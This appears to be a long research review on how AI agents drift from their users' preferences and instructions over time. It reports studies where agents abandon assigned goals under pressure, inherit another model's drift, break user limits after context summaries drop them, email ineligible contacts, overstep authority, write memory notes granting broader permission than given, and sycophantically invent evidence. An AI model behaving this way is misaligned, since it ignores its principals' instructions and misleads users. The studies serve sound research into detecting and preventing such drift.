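Schrage, in *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, argues that the usual worry about disloyal agents overlooks a problem with the principal, the person the agent acts for. He builds on the economist Thomas Schelling, who described self-control as a contest between a person's present and future selves. A perfectly faithful agent can still serve the wrong self, because by default it acts for whichever one gives the instructions.

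Schrage's main example is a chief financial officer whose agent handles vendor renewals. The CFO has told it to flag any renewal over 5 percent before accepting it, but at 11 p.m. tells it to push one through. Schrage wants the agent to record the conflict and show it to the CFO, rather than comply or refuse. Under his proposed "charter", a set of standing instructions, the agent would respond to a major decision by asking which of four things had changed (an assumption, the criterion for success, a constraint or a trade-off) instead of asking for a simple confirmation. The CFO could still override the rule, but would have to do so knowingly.

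Schrage would also track the gap between the recorded plan and what happened, which he calls commitment drift. He doesn't want to eliminate every such gap, because an agent that always enforced the old plan would hold the person to their past preferences and stop them from changing in ways they hadn't already decided on.

The charter's author is also one of the selves, so it needs explaining why the self who writes rules in the morning should have authority over the one who breaks them at night. Schrage answers that no self is superior and that the charter gets its authority from being written deliberately and at a distance from temptation. But those conditions suit the planning self, and some people plan badly. Someone who resolves every January to work through every weekend may see more clearly on a tired Friday. The charter is easier to defend as a way to get a second look at a decision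 than as a way to find out which self is right.

Schrage also takes seriously the complaint that constant questions about which self is in charge would take away much of what makes life enjoyable, and he limits the scheme to important decisions.

### The self she hopes to become

Another option is to serve the person the user would like to be. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes AI advisors that infer a person's shifting values from past and present data and help them reflect on who they want to become. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) works out what such an advisor should do when that goal changes.

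Lang's advisor keeps two models of the user, one of her as she is and one of the person she aspires to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap between them. Suppose she is a lapsed vegetarian who has said she wants to give up meat again, and a generous host offers her a meat dish. The advisor reminds her of her aim, and she replies that this isn't who she is. The advisor may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may be disowning a value she still holds because living up to it is hard. The last possibility involves what philosophers call akrasia, acting against one's own better judgment. The advisor could miss a real change by sticking to its old model, or give her excuses by accepting whatever she says.

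Lang proposes that the advisor and the user reason it through together. The advisor asks what has changed and why, explains its own doubts, and expects a better explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated. If the user feels she has betrayed herself, that would suggest akrasia, while feeling estranged from her old aspiration would suggest a real change. Neither sign is conclusive. Huckleberry Finn, for example, feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, even though he is right to do it. If the conversation settles nothing, the advisor should leave its models as they are and wait.

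This procedure works well for a vegetarian who changes her mind over dinner, but it is less suited to gradual drift, because the advisor asks for less justification when a change is small. A long series of small changes could pass without a serious conversation, although Lang recognizes that values sometimes shift too subtly for anyone to notice. The advisor would also need to compare the user with how she was a year ago.

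A deeper problem is that the advisor helps write the description of the user that it measures her against. People tend to defer to machines more than they should. If the advisor tells a user that she has always cared about animals, she may believe it and come to care about them more. Lang replies that friends, advertisers and politicians already influence people's values, and that a cautious advisor can stick to brief, neutral statements by default. But because the description may itself have influenced the user, her later agreement is weak evidence that it was accurate when it was written.

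### Values distinct from preferences

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences, whether earlier or later, are the wrong starting point. A record of choices mixes values with impulse purchases, social pressure, addiction and passing fads, and ranking the options doesn't separate them. The paper proposes representing values with more structure, including the reasons behind them and how they support one another. In one version, a value is something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice and cares about for more than its usefulness in getting something else.

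They use the term "value collapse" for what can happen without such a structure, when users drift from the many things they originally cared about toward thin goals that are easy to optimize. For example, someone tells an assistant that she is interested in "healthy living", and the assistant starts improving her biomarkers. She may have meant the joy of moving around outdoors, but after months of being congratulated on her numbers, she may care mainly about them. The shopper's instruction could collapse similarly if first the agent and then the shopper came to take "sustainable" to mean a high environmental rating.

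Value collapse can therefore happen even when the agent acts in line with the user's current stated preferences. If she now asks for better biomarkers, an agent that delivers them is following her instructions. The loss would be visible only in comparison with what she originally cared about.

Edelman and colleagues cite an experiment as evidence that people can state values in this richer form. A language model interviewed participants about difficult questions, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants then judged which values would make someone wiser in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent considered the process and the result fair, even if their own value did not win. This finding is encouraging, but the experiment concerned how a chatbot should answer a shared question. It did not test whether an agent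 acting for one person could use such values for a year without distorting them.

Separating values from preferences also gives someone the power to decide which is which. The takeaway user may be enjoying her free evenings again and now see cooking as a chore she was brought up to admire. An agent that treats takeaway as a fleeting want would override her while claiming to serve her values. Edelman and colleagues accept that any such scheme has to take a stance on what can count as a value, though they want to leave the content of those values to each person. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, and say that how to distinguish real moral assistance from subtle manipulation is an open question.

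No position gives an agent a rule that covers every case. An agent has especially strong reason to ask the user what changed when its own conduct may have produced the preference it relies on.

### Would a perfectly rational user be safe?

Asking helps only if the user can reason well about what the agent has shown her. Yao (2026) argues in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* that even perfect reasoning would not prevent drift. In this account, a system's guesses about the user stay in the conversation and shape its next guesses, so its replies depend less and less on what she has just written. In Yao's example, a tired worker keeps refusing to write a report, and the chatbot treats her continued replies as evidence that she wants to write the report.

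Yao uses "structural drift" to mean the drift that remains when the user is ideally rational and the setting is as simple as possible, and treats it as a lower bound on drift in real use. Yao bases this claim on a simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026).

The simulated user wants to know whether some claim is true, such as whether vaccines are safe. The claim is true, but she starts out thinking it has a 50 percent chance of being true. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, chosen at random with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing toward the truth. With probability $\pi$ it is sycophantic and reports the piece of evidence that would best support the opinion she just stated, even if it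 has to invent it. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two at random. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to learn from evidence, but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is always impartial.

Each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so she becomes 99 percent sure of the falsehood once misleading replies outnumber accurate ones by 12. This happens in fewer than 1 percent of conversations with an impartial chatbot, but in half of them at $\pi = 1$. Even at $\pi = 0.1$, it is significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each value of $\pi$. They cite measurements that put $\pi$ at 50 to 70 percent for leading models.

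The feedback between user and chatbot does much of the damage. If $b$ is her current belief in the falsehood, the chance that the next reply supports it is

$$\pi b + 0.4(1-\pi)$$

For $\pi = 0.5$, this exceeds one half when $b$ is above 0.6. One misleading reply at the start brings $b$ to exactly 0.6, and after a second she tends to move further from the truth as the conversation continues. She is calculating correctly from a wrong assumption about her source.

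The result depends heavily on several of the model's assumptions, the first being that the chatbot is sycophantic. Without sycophancy or invented evidence, the spiral nearly disappears. The simulation therefore shows that a biased source can mislead a rational listener, not that long interaction causes drift by itself. A chatbot that invents evidence at random, without regard to her opinion, also misleads her, but less often.

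If the chatbot may select facts but never invent them, the rate of spiraling falls, though it still rises with $\pi$. If the user instead knows that the chatbot may be flattering her and estimates how often, her risk falls sharply but stays above the impartial baseline for $\pi$ between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the flattery is so frequent that she learns to discount it. With an informed user, restricting the chatbot to true facts makes it mislead her more often, probably because selection is harder to detect than invention.

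The user also has no other source of evidence. If she saw one more piece of evidence of the same quality in every round, and nobody had selected it, then for $\pi = 0.5$ the belief at which the conversation starts to pull her further from the truth would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. A shopper who sometimes looks at the store's own price list has such a source.

Yao also claims that drift can slow but never reverse unless someone clears the context. The simulation gives this little support, since a user's belief can move back toward the truth after an impartial reply, and many conversations end there. Yao describes the framework as qualitative and says that no controlled experiment has tested it. Yao proposes ending the conversation as a remedy, but this would do little about an agent that carries its guesses into the next one through memory.

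The simulation is also about beliefs, and it counts a belief as a delusion because there is a fixed truth to compare it with. Similarly, if a user is unsure whether she enjoys cooking, an agent could back whatever she said last until she became confidently wrong about her own tastes. But the user in the dinner example isn't wrong about anything, because by the second period she does value takeaway at 9. To call her misled, someone would first have to decide what she ought to want, which is the same choice a designer makes in picking a privileged reward function.

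## Experiments on agents in long tasks

The detergent example assumed that an agent compares each order with the last one. Researchers have looked for similar behavior by giving agents a goal, having them work toward it for dozens of steps, and checking whether their later choices still serve it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that goal drift is hard to detect while it happens. Experimenters avoid this problem by designing tasks in which every choice has a known right answer, so their instructions are all less vague than the shopper's.

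### The simulated stock trader

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) in charge of a simulated investment fund. Newer models have since surpassed all four, but later experiments reuse the design.

Each step represented one quarter of trading, in which the agent saw new prices and bought or sold stocks. Its system prompt, or standing instructions, told it either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The profitable stocks had high emissions, so it couldn't do both.

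In the first test, the agent traded for 30 steps under pressure to abandon its goal, though no message included an instruction to change it. The agent received emails from unhappy investors, articles about more successful rivals and technical questions on unrelated subjects. Once it began to drift, it also received articles praising its new strategy.

The drift score compares this run with a baseline run without pressure. Let $\phi$ be the share of the available money that the agent puts into stocks that serve its goal, with $\phi_b$ for the baseline run and $\phi_e$ for the run under pressure. Then

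$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

If the agent invests 80 percent of its money in line with its goal in the baseline run and 60 percent under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The highest possible score is 1. Arike and colleagues averaged the score over 20 pairs of runs. A run that follows the goal more closely than its baseline scores 0 instead of a negative number, so chance alone can produce a small positive average. If runs differed from their baselines by 0.1, equally often in each direction, the average would be 0.05 even though no agent had drifted.

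The measured scores were much larger. When the prompt simply stated the goal, they ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. Telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

In the second test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily to serve its emissions goal, then notice that the fund had reached its target and switch back. A shopper might similarly tell her agent to buy the cheapest products until she has paid off her credit card. The profit phase lasted from 2 to 64 steps. The longest phases averaged about 91,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the 10 scored steps that followed brought the total past 100,000.

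This test also scored inaction, measured as the share of the final portfolio still in high-emission stocks minus the same share in the baseline run. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps, with no outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for actions in all 240 runs. However, the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, reports that it scored 0.72 for inaction after the longest phase with pressure added. It bought the right stocks but kept high-emission ones it should have sold. The other models also drifted more through inaction than through action. An agent that drifts this way might choose every new product correctly but never cancel an old subscription.

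### Why the trader kept going

Arike and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time to find the cause of the drift. They found that length alone explained little. The original instruction is tens of thousands of tokens back after 32 steps, so it might have less effect on the model. To test this, they replaced the whole temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift fell sharply for every model, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction score.

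Arike and colleagues suspected that the drift came from pattern-matching, the tendency of a model to continue whatever its record shows it doing. To test this, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies and actions with random strings. The more random strings the record contained, the worse the agent did afterward. The models that drifted most in the original test also tended to be the most affected, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and they call the result suggestive.

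A further check in the peer-reviewed version seems more convincing. At the end of the temporary phase, the researchers cleared the agent's conversation, including its record of chasing profit, but kept its portfolio and instructions. Drift no longer rose with the length of the phase, and the agent returned to the goal in its instructions about as well after 64 steps as after 2.

In another experiment, models continued each other's records. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record. Sonnet had never bought the wrong stocks when continuing its own record, but it began to do so when continuing GPT-4o mini's. Few of the individual differences were significant.

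Arike and colleagues advised against using the test to compare later models because the best model had already scored almost perfectly. They also doubted that real agents would face such stark choices or such persistent pressure.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran newer models through the same simulation. Their score describes the portfolio at a single step $t$:

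$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{money in line with the goal} - \text{money against it}}{\text{total budget}}$$

An agent with 80 percent of its money in the right stocks and 20 percent in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. This score returns to zero if the agent recovers, unlike the original score.

Over 30 steps of direct pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at zero drift, apart from minor fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then gave each newer model a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its profit goal. The newer model continued the run for 10 more steps, with the instruction to maximize profit and the pressure still in place. In a second version, GPT-4o mini completed a temporary phase and 10 further steps before the newer model took over.

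In a third test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions, and the model continued trading from its own record for another 10 steps. "Thinking" models in the table write out their reasoning before they act.

| Model | Direct pressure | Continuing GPT-4o mini's drifted run | Continuing GPT-4o mini after a 32-step temporary phase | Own record, goal reversed |
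|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Held | Recovered | Recovered | Switched |
| GPT-5 mini | Held | Recovered | Not reliably | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Held | Not reliably | Not reliably | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Held | Adopted the drift | Not reliably | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Held | Not reliably | Not reliably | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Held | Not reliably | Not reliably | Kept the old goal |
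| Qwen3-235B | Held | Adopted the drift | Not reliably | Kept the old goal |

Models that failed to recover had often identified the right goal. After the 32-step phase, most of them put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental ones that GPT-4o mini had bought.

This experiment is the closest laboratory case of an agent treating past conduct as its reference point. Qwen3-235B resisted 30 steps of pressure when its record showed no earlier lapses. It gave in, and moved further from the goal, when it had the same goal and the same kind of pressure but a record of someone else giving in. The difference was what the agent appeared to have done already. The shopper's agent was in a similar position in April, when its record showed that it had paid $10.50 for detergent.

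The match is not exact, because GPT-4o mini's record already showed a large departure, which the new agent continued, whereas the detergent price rose by a little each time. If agents measure from their latest choice, they should go a step beyond the departure they start from, whether it is small or large. Menon and colleagues did not vary the size of the starting departure. They also used a single GPT-4o mini run for the pressure test, so the ten repetitions give little evidence of how other records would affect these models.

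Some of the apparent drift was confusion about the instruction. The original strong prompt didn't make clear that the agent's "budget" included stocks it already held. When Menon and colleagues stated this explicitly, GPT-5 mini, which had struggled to recover, did so consistently, but most other models improved little or not at all.

How closely a model followed the system prompt also did not predict whether it would recover from an inherited record. In a separate test where a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from OpenAI. Yet it was among the worst at recovering.

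The goal-reversal result can be read more innocently than the others. The researchers edited the original prompt without telling the agent, so it saw 15 steps of its own trading that contradicted its instructions, with no explanation. Still, a user would have good reason to complain if her agent kept following an instruction she had replaced.

The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths pushed it to prioritize by medical need. Most models that took over from GPT-4o mini in this setting recovered fully. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but say differences in length or in the models' own values may also explain the result. With five runs per condition, they could not separate these explanations.

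If the finding holds outside the simulation, it is relevant to providers upgrading their agents. A new model that would have handled the shopper's instruction well in January could take over in November, with ten months of greener orders in its record, and treat those orders as standard practice.

### Coding agents and the values they favor

In the trading tests, agents drifted in whichever direction the messages pushed them, though farther in some directions than in others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's own values make some instructions harder to keep following than others.

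The researchers gave coding agents 12 programming requests in a row, in random order, along with a file of standing instructions. One version of the file told the agent to write test passwords directly into the code, which is convenient but insecure, and another told it not to. Two other pairs of files set efficiency against security and useful data against privacy. In half the experiments, the code contained comments arguing against the instruction. Some were written as friendly tips from a colleague and others as compliance notices backed by the legal department. They ran each experiment ten times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, and used a program to check each piece of code for violations.

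GPT-5 mini's violations rose most steeply. It was told to skip repeated security checks for speed but encountered comments in favor of the checks, and by the ninth request it violated the instruction in every run. Deliberate violations, which a second model identified by looking for clear signs of intent, rose from zero to 100 percent by the same request. Under pressure, both GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 increasingly refused to write passwords into the code. When GPT-5 mini was told to pass on personal data without anonymizing it, it never violated the instruction without the comments but did so on nearly every request with them.

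The same two models barely drifted in the opposite direction. When told to protect privacy or security, they kept doing so regardless of the comments. Grok Code Fast 1, however, stopped anonymizing data in response to comments that this made the data less useful, and it told the user it was doing so.

Saebo and colleagues list accumulated context as one of three factors in drift, alongside the model's values and outside pressure. The requests came in random order, so harder tasks late in the session can't explain the drift. But the experiment can't separate the effect of a long session from the effect of reading the same argument repeatedly, because by the ninth request the agent had also read many more comments arguing against its instruction. Without the comments, violations mostly stayed low. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 still left out more of the required passwords over time, but the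 second model found no sign of intent, so these may have been mistakes.

One could also object that some of this drift was good judgment. If an employee is told to store raw personal data and then finds a notice saying that auditors have called this a critical violation, the employee should ask someone before continuing. The scoring leaves out steps where the agent refused, so agents got no credit for stopping.

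Drift toward caution also counts as drift, and it is relevant to the shopper's problem because a model's values could bias its errors in one direction. Saebo and colleagues did not test sustainability, but a model that favored it as GPT-5 mini favors security would tend to interpret "small" generously.

### Notes to a later self

The trading and coding agents worked in one continuous session. An agent that shops for a year works across many sessions, and anything it carries from one to the next has to pass through memory or notes.

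*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes an experiment that tracked a change from one session to the next. The researchers ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in which each agent summarized a technical document as "Worker C" on a team of four. Half the agents had their work accepted quickly. The other half went through five or six rounds of revision, in which a manager rejected adequate work without saying what was wrong with it. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's tone and whether poor workers risked being shut down and replaced. Afterward, each agent rated political statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

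Repetitive work made the agents more critical of the system they worked in, and they agreed more strongly that society needs radical restructuring. The shift was small, 0.1 to 0.3 points, or about 2 to 5 percent of the scale. Because the agents' answers varied little, the shift was as much as 0.6 standard deviations for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pay and manners made no large difference.

In a follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote a short note for a future instance of themselves, and new agents read these notes before doing the easy version of the job. Those that read notes from overworked agents gave more critical answers on average. The notes mostly described the working conditions and seldom mentioned politics. In one, Gemini 3 Pro advised its successor to watch out for arbitrarily enforced rules.

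The experiment measured the agents' survey answers, not how well or how faithfully they worked. The researchers describe the agents as role-playing, and some agents showed in their writing that they knew they were in a study. An agent that gets a questionnaire about labor unions after an hour as a mistreated worker can probably guess what character is expected. The result about the notes is more useful here than the political result. A note can change how the next agent responds without instructing it to, and a user who read the note would probably see nothing wrong.

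### When the summary leaves out the limits

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during long sessions the software around an agent periodically replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. The summary usually keeps the task and the progress made on it, but it may leave out a limit that the user stated at the start.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks, each with a rule early in the session and a later request that would break it. With the full conversation in view, no model broke a rule. After one round of summarizing, they did so in 30 percent of cases. Violations were at 0 percent when the rule survived in the summary and 38 percent when it didn't. (The second figure also includes sessions in which someone tried to get the rule dropped.)

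Violations rose most for ordinary preferences. The increase was 50 percentage points for arbitrary rules, such as a ban on purchases above $100, but only 6 points for safety rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing someone's Social Security number. The effect also depended on where the rule was stored. In a smaller test with three models, summarizing had no effect on rules in the system prompt, which the software preserved, but it raised violations by 50 points for a user's standing instructions and by 45 points for entries in memory. The shopper's instruction would be stored in one of these last two places.

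Chen deliberately used very short summaries. Cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived from 88 percent to 23 percent and raised the violation rate from 7 percent to 28 percent. The 30 percent figure therefore depends heavily on how the software is set up. Copying the rules back in after each summary, which took about 47 tokens, brought violations back to zero.

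Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, found the same pattern in 1,800 runs with five models, across 16 kinds of office and technical work. When a summary kept the limits on what the agent could do, the agent never overstepped them. When the researchers removed the limits from the summary, the agent overstepped them 87 percent of the time. They removed the limits on purpose, so the study doesn't measure how often summaries leave them out.

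An instruction can also lose its effect while it is still in the conversation. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models eight formatting rules during a simulated debugging job. Some rules required the models to include something, and others prohibited something. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73 percent of the time at turn 5 and 33 percent at turn 16, but it always included a required incident number. Two of the other three models with detailed records showed a similar difference between the two kinds of rule. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly all the rules throughout.

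Gamage attributes the decline to the growing volume of text, which seems to conflict with Arike and colleagues' finding that distance hardly matters. The kind of text may explain the difference. Arike and colleagues padded the conversation with one repeated token, while Gamage added long descriptions of software tools. In the two models where Gamage checked this, the content of the descriptions accounted for most or all of the effect. Pattern-matching may also have contributed, because each reply with bullet points becomes an example for the next one.

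A rule about bullet points is very different from a rule about spending money, and Gamage says that nobody has yet tested whether more meaningful rules fade at the same rate. If they do, one part of the shopper's instruction would fade faster than the other. "Prefer the sustainable product" is a requirement, while "when the price difference is small" works more like a prohibition on paying too much. The agent would keep buying sustainable products but stop limiting how much extra it pays for them.

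### Removing the agent's plan

One remedy is to store the agent's commitments outside the conversation, so that they aren't lost when the conversation is summarized. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) built such an agent to play simple video games whose rules it had to discover. The language model proposed goals and theories, while ordinary code stored the current plan and showed it to the model at each step.

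The agent's rate of abandoning the plan was 0.00 with the plan in place and 1.00 when Arjmandi removed only the plan. The rate of a second type of error, acting on the wrong object, stayed at zero. Arjmandi concludes that "goal drift" covers different failures that each need their own fix.

The evidence for this is very thin. The jump from 0.00 to 1.00 comes from one game and two scored runs without the plan, since a third run produced no score. The agent did not complete a level in any of the project's 52 runs.

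The measure is also a problem. To score an agent that has no plan, the software works out which plan the full system would have made and counts every departure from it as abandonment. The agent never sees this plan, so it could be pursuing a different and equally sensible one and still score 1.00. The result confirms that the stored plan was steering the agent, but it does not show that an agent without one forgets what it set out to do.

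### A purpose nobody wrote down

Many users never give their agent a clear statement of purpose. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) studies what this might mean for a small company, using a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and 415 contacts. The agent, running on a DeepSeek model, had to email quarterly results to clients. In the main comparison, only 14 contacts were eligible to receive the email, which required being a current client, counting as a professional investor, and having agreed to marketing.

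A simulated manager complained six times that the agent was reaching too few people, but never permitted it to contact anyone else. When the agent's instructions stated the three conditions for contacting someone, it emailed people who didn't meet them in 4 of 15 runs. When the instructions said only that it helped with client communications and quarterly reporting, it did so in 13 of 15 runs, and in the worst run it emailed 220 people. That difference is too large to put down to chance. The number of complaints seemed to matter less. When the manager complained three times and the instructions stated the conditions, the agent emailed people who didn't meet them in 2 of 15 runs, but the groups are too small to tell whether this differs from the 4 of 15 with six complaints.

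Even with clear instructions, the agent dropped at least one condition from its searches in all 15 runs. Usually it looked at the longer list this produced but didn't use it. This may be an early sign of trouble, but someone who reviewed only the emails would have missed it. Which condition it dropped depended on the company's data. It ignored consent where that added the most names, and investor status where that was enough to enlarge the list a good deal.

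Only one of the two conditions tests drift from a stated preference. In it, the agent was told to contact only consenting clients, so emailing others departs from that preference. In the other, the agent had a vague job description and no stated limits to drift from, so its 13 bad runs are better evidence of how it fills gaps in its instructions. Voroshilov did not run the vague instructions without the complaints, so the study can't show whether vagueness alone would have caused the problem. With clear instructions and no complaints, the agent stayed within its limits in all ten runs, except where the company's own records contradicted each other.

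Voroshilov sells advice on AI governance and scored the runs alone. He was testing his own framework, which prevented every breach. The check on a second model was two runs with GPT-4o, and both went wrong in the same way. He calls the study an existence proof, which seems right.

### From simulated quarters to real months

Thirty steps of the trading simulation represent seven and a half years, and the longest runs represent more than eighteen, but the agent completes them in a single conversation with every past trade in view. A shopping agent would more likely start a new session for each order and read a summary of the earlier ones. The emptied-conversation test suggests that new sessions could reduce drift, since agents without a record of their past conduct returned to their instructions. But the experiments on notes and summaries suggest that drift could get worse if the summaries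 pass on the agent's habits without the user's limit. No experiment here combined new sessions with summaries for anything close to a year. A run of 100,000 tokens is also short compared with the simulated vending business that Menon and colleagues cite, which ran for over 20 million.

Agents in these tests face pressure far more often than the shopper's agent would, so the scores probably overestimate ordinary drift. Even in these tests, most newer models resisted direct pressure. But agents can exceed their authority without pressure. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found them doing so within single tasks, though the researchers had designed the tasks to offer a tempting shortcut.

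The stark choices could bias the results the other way. An agent told to maximize profit can easily recognize a low-profit stock as a mistake, and many models in the inheritance tests identified the right goal. The shopper's agent has no such obvious mistake to notice, because each of its detergent orders fits some reading of "small". A model that scores zero in the trading simulation could therefore still raise what she pays from $10.50 to $12.90.

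Short tests also can't rule out rare failures. In Saebo and colleagues' experiments on efficiency and security, Haiku 4.5 committed no violations in ten runs of 12 requests each. If all 120 requests were independent, this result would still be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 2.5 percent (at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, an agent that placed 100 orders a year would have a 92 percent chance of at least one violation that year. But the requests probably weren't independent. In the same experiments, Grok Code Fast 1 broke its instruction at every step of one run and never in the other nine. If whole runs fail together, ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent of runs.

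The simulations also don't include a user who might notice drift and respond by returning a product, questioning a charge or repeating the original instruction halfway through. In real use, such corrections might stop drift early, unless the user, like the shopper, has stopped checking.

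## Experiments on how agents infer and remember preferences

In the trading simulation, the researchers gave the agents one written goal. A shopping agent instead has a sentence or two from its user and a growing record of her orders. It has to infer most of her preferences from that record and remember them correctly.

### A written instruction against thirteen choices

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, for example a guaranteed prize or a chance of a larger one. Each person then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and could look back at their earlier choices while writing it. The agent's decisions could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write the prompt well. Finally, they chose from 13 new but similar pairs, and the researchers checked how many of those choices an agent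 running on Claude Opus 4.5 could predict.

An agent that knew nothing about the person correctly predicted 65 percent of their choices. It predicted 71 percent when given the person's prompt and 74 percent when given their 13 earlier choices. Two earlier choices were enough to predict as well as with the prompt, as long as they came from the harder questions.

The weakness seems to come from how people write prompts. When Claude wrote a prompt based on the same 13 choices, the predictions of an agent given only that prompt were correct 73 percent of the time. Claude's prompts averaged about 1,550 characters, compared with about 240 for people's prompts.

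People also couldn't reliably tell which agent served them better. Excluding ties, 56 percent picked the more accurate one to decide for them, which is not significantly better than chance. For 28 percent of people, relying on their prompt worked better than relying on their choices, so replacing instructions with observation would serve them worse.

Designers have good reason to want agents to infer preferences, because watching someone choose takes no effort from that person and, on average, works slightly better than asking. But the people in this experiment made their own choices, whereas the shopper's agent made most of the choices in her order history.

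When the prompt and the choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49 percent of the time. A user who switched between these models could get noticeably different decisions from the same instruction.

### When one prediction in four is wrong

An agent that is right 74 percent of the time makes between three and four mistakes in 13 decisions, on average. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting five decisions in a row right is $0.74^5$, or about 22 percent, and for ten in a row it is about 5 percent. At one decision a week, the agent would choose differently from the user about 13 or 14 times a year.

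Many of these mistakes would do little harm. The agent that saw people's choices was right 99 percent of the time on easy questions, where one lottery was clearly better, and about 70 percent of the time on the rest. Some of the misses may come from people's own inconsistency, since someone facing two nearly equal options might choose differently on another day. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75 percent correctly, which suggests that the agent was already using most of the information in those choices.

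As with the detergent prices, mistakes in the same direction cause more drift than mistakes that cancel out, but a score of 74 percent doesn't show which kind an agent makes.

### How a remark becomes a rule

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe the usual design of an agent's memory in three steps:

$$M = \text{Extract}(D), \qquad R(q) = \text{Retrieve}(q, M), \qquad y = G(q, R(q))$$

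$D$ is the record of past conversations and $M$ is the set of memories taken from it. When a new request $q$ arrives, the software retrieves some memories, $R(q)$, and the model $G$ uses them to produce its answer $y$.

Suppose the shopper is returning a shirt in March and tells her agent, "Just go ahead, you don't need to check with me." During extraction, a language model reads the conversation and writes a short statement such as "User does not want to confirm actions," which leaves out that she was talking about returning a shirt.

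Many systems then merge and summarize what they have extracted. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes software that finds the most similar memories and compresses them into more abstract ones. Such software could merge her remark about the shirt with another about a delivery time into "prefers a hands-off agent", a preference she never stated.

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that kept summarizing and rewriting lessons from past tasks improved briefly or leveled off, then declined, in some cases until they did worse than agents with no memory. One cause was that they combined experiences that had little in common. These memories were about how to do a task rather than what a user likes, but the software handles both in much the same way.

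To store a memory, the system usually saves the text along with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, explain how retrieval works from there. The software turns the new request into an embedding $q$ as well, and compares it with the embedding $v_m$ of each memory:

$$S(q, v_m) = \frac{q \cdot v_m}{\|q\|\,\|v_m\|}$$

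The score is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. The software takes the memories with the highest scores, perhaps the top five, and gives them to the model with the request. The formula doesn't check whether a memory should affect the task, so a system that always returns its top five will do so even when none of them is relevant. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found that memory systems retrieved many entries for questions unrelated to the user's past conversations.

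By December, the agent may be handling loyalty points using a note that its user doesn't want to confirm actions, with no way to tell that the note came from a conversation about a shirt.

### Notes broader than the instruction

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) gave five Claude models 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. Of the 599 notes, 93 percent recorded broader permission than the user had given, by about two levels on a five-level scale.

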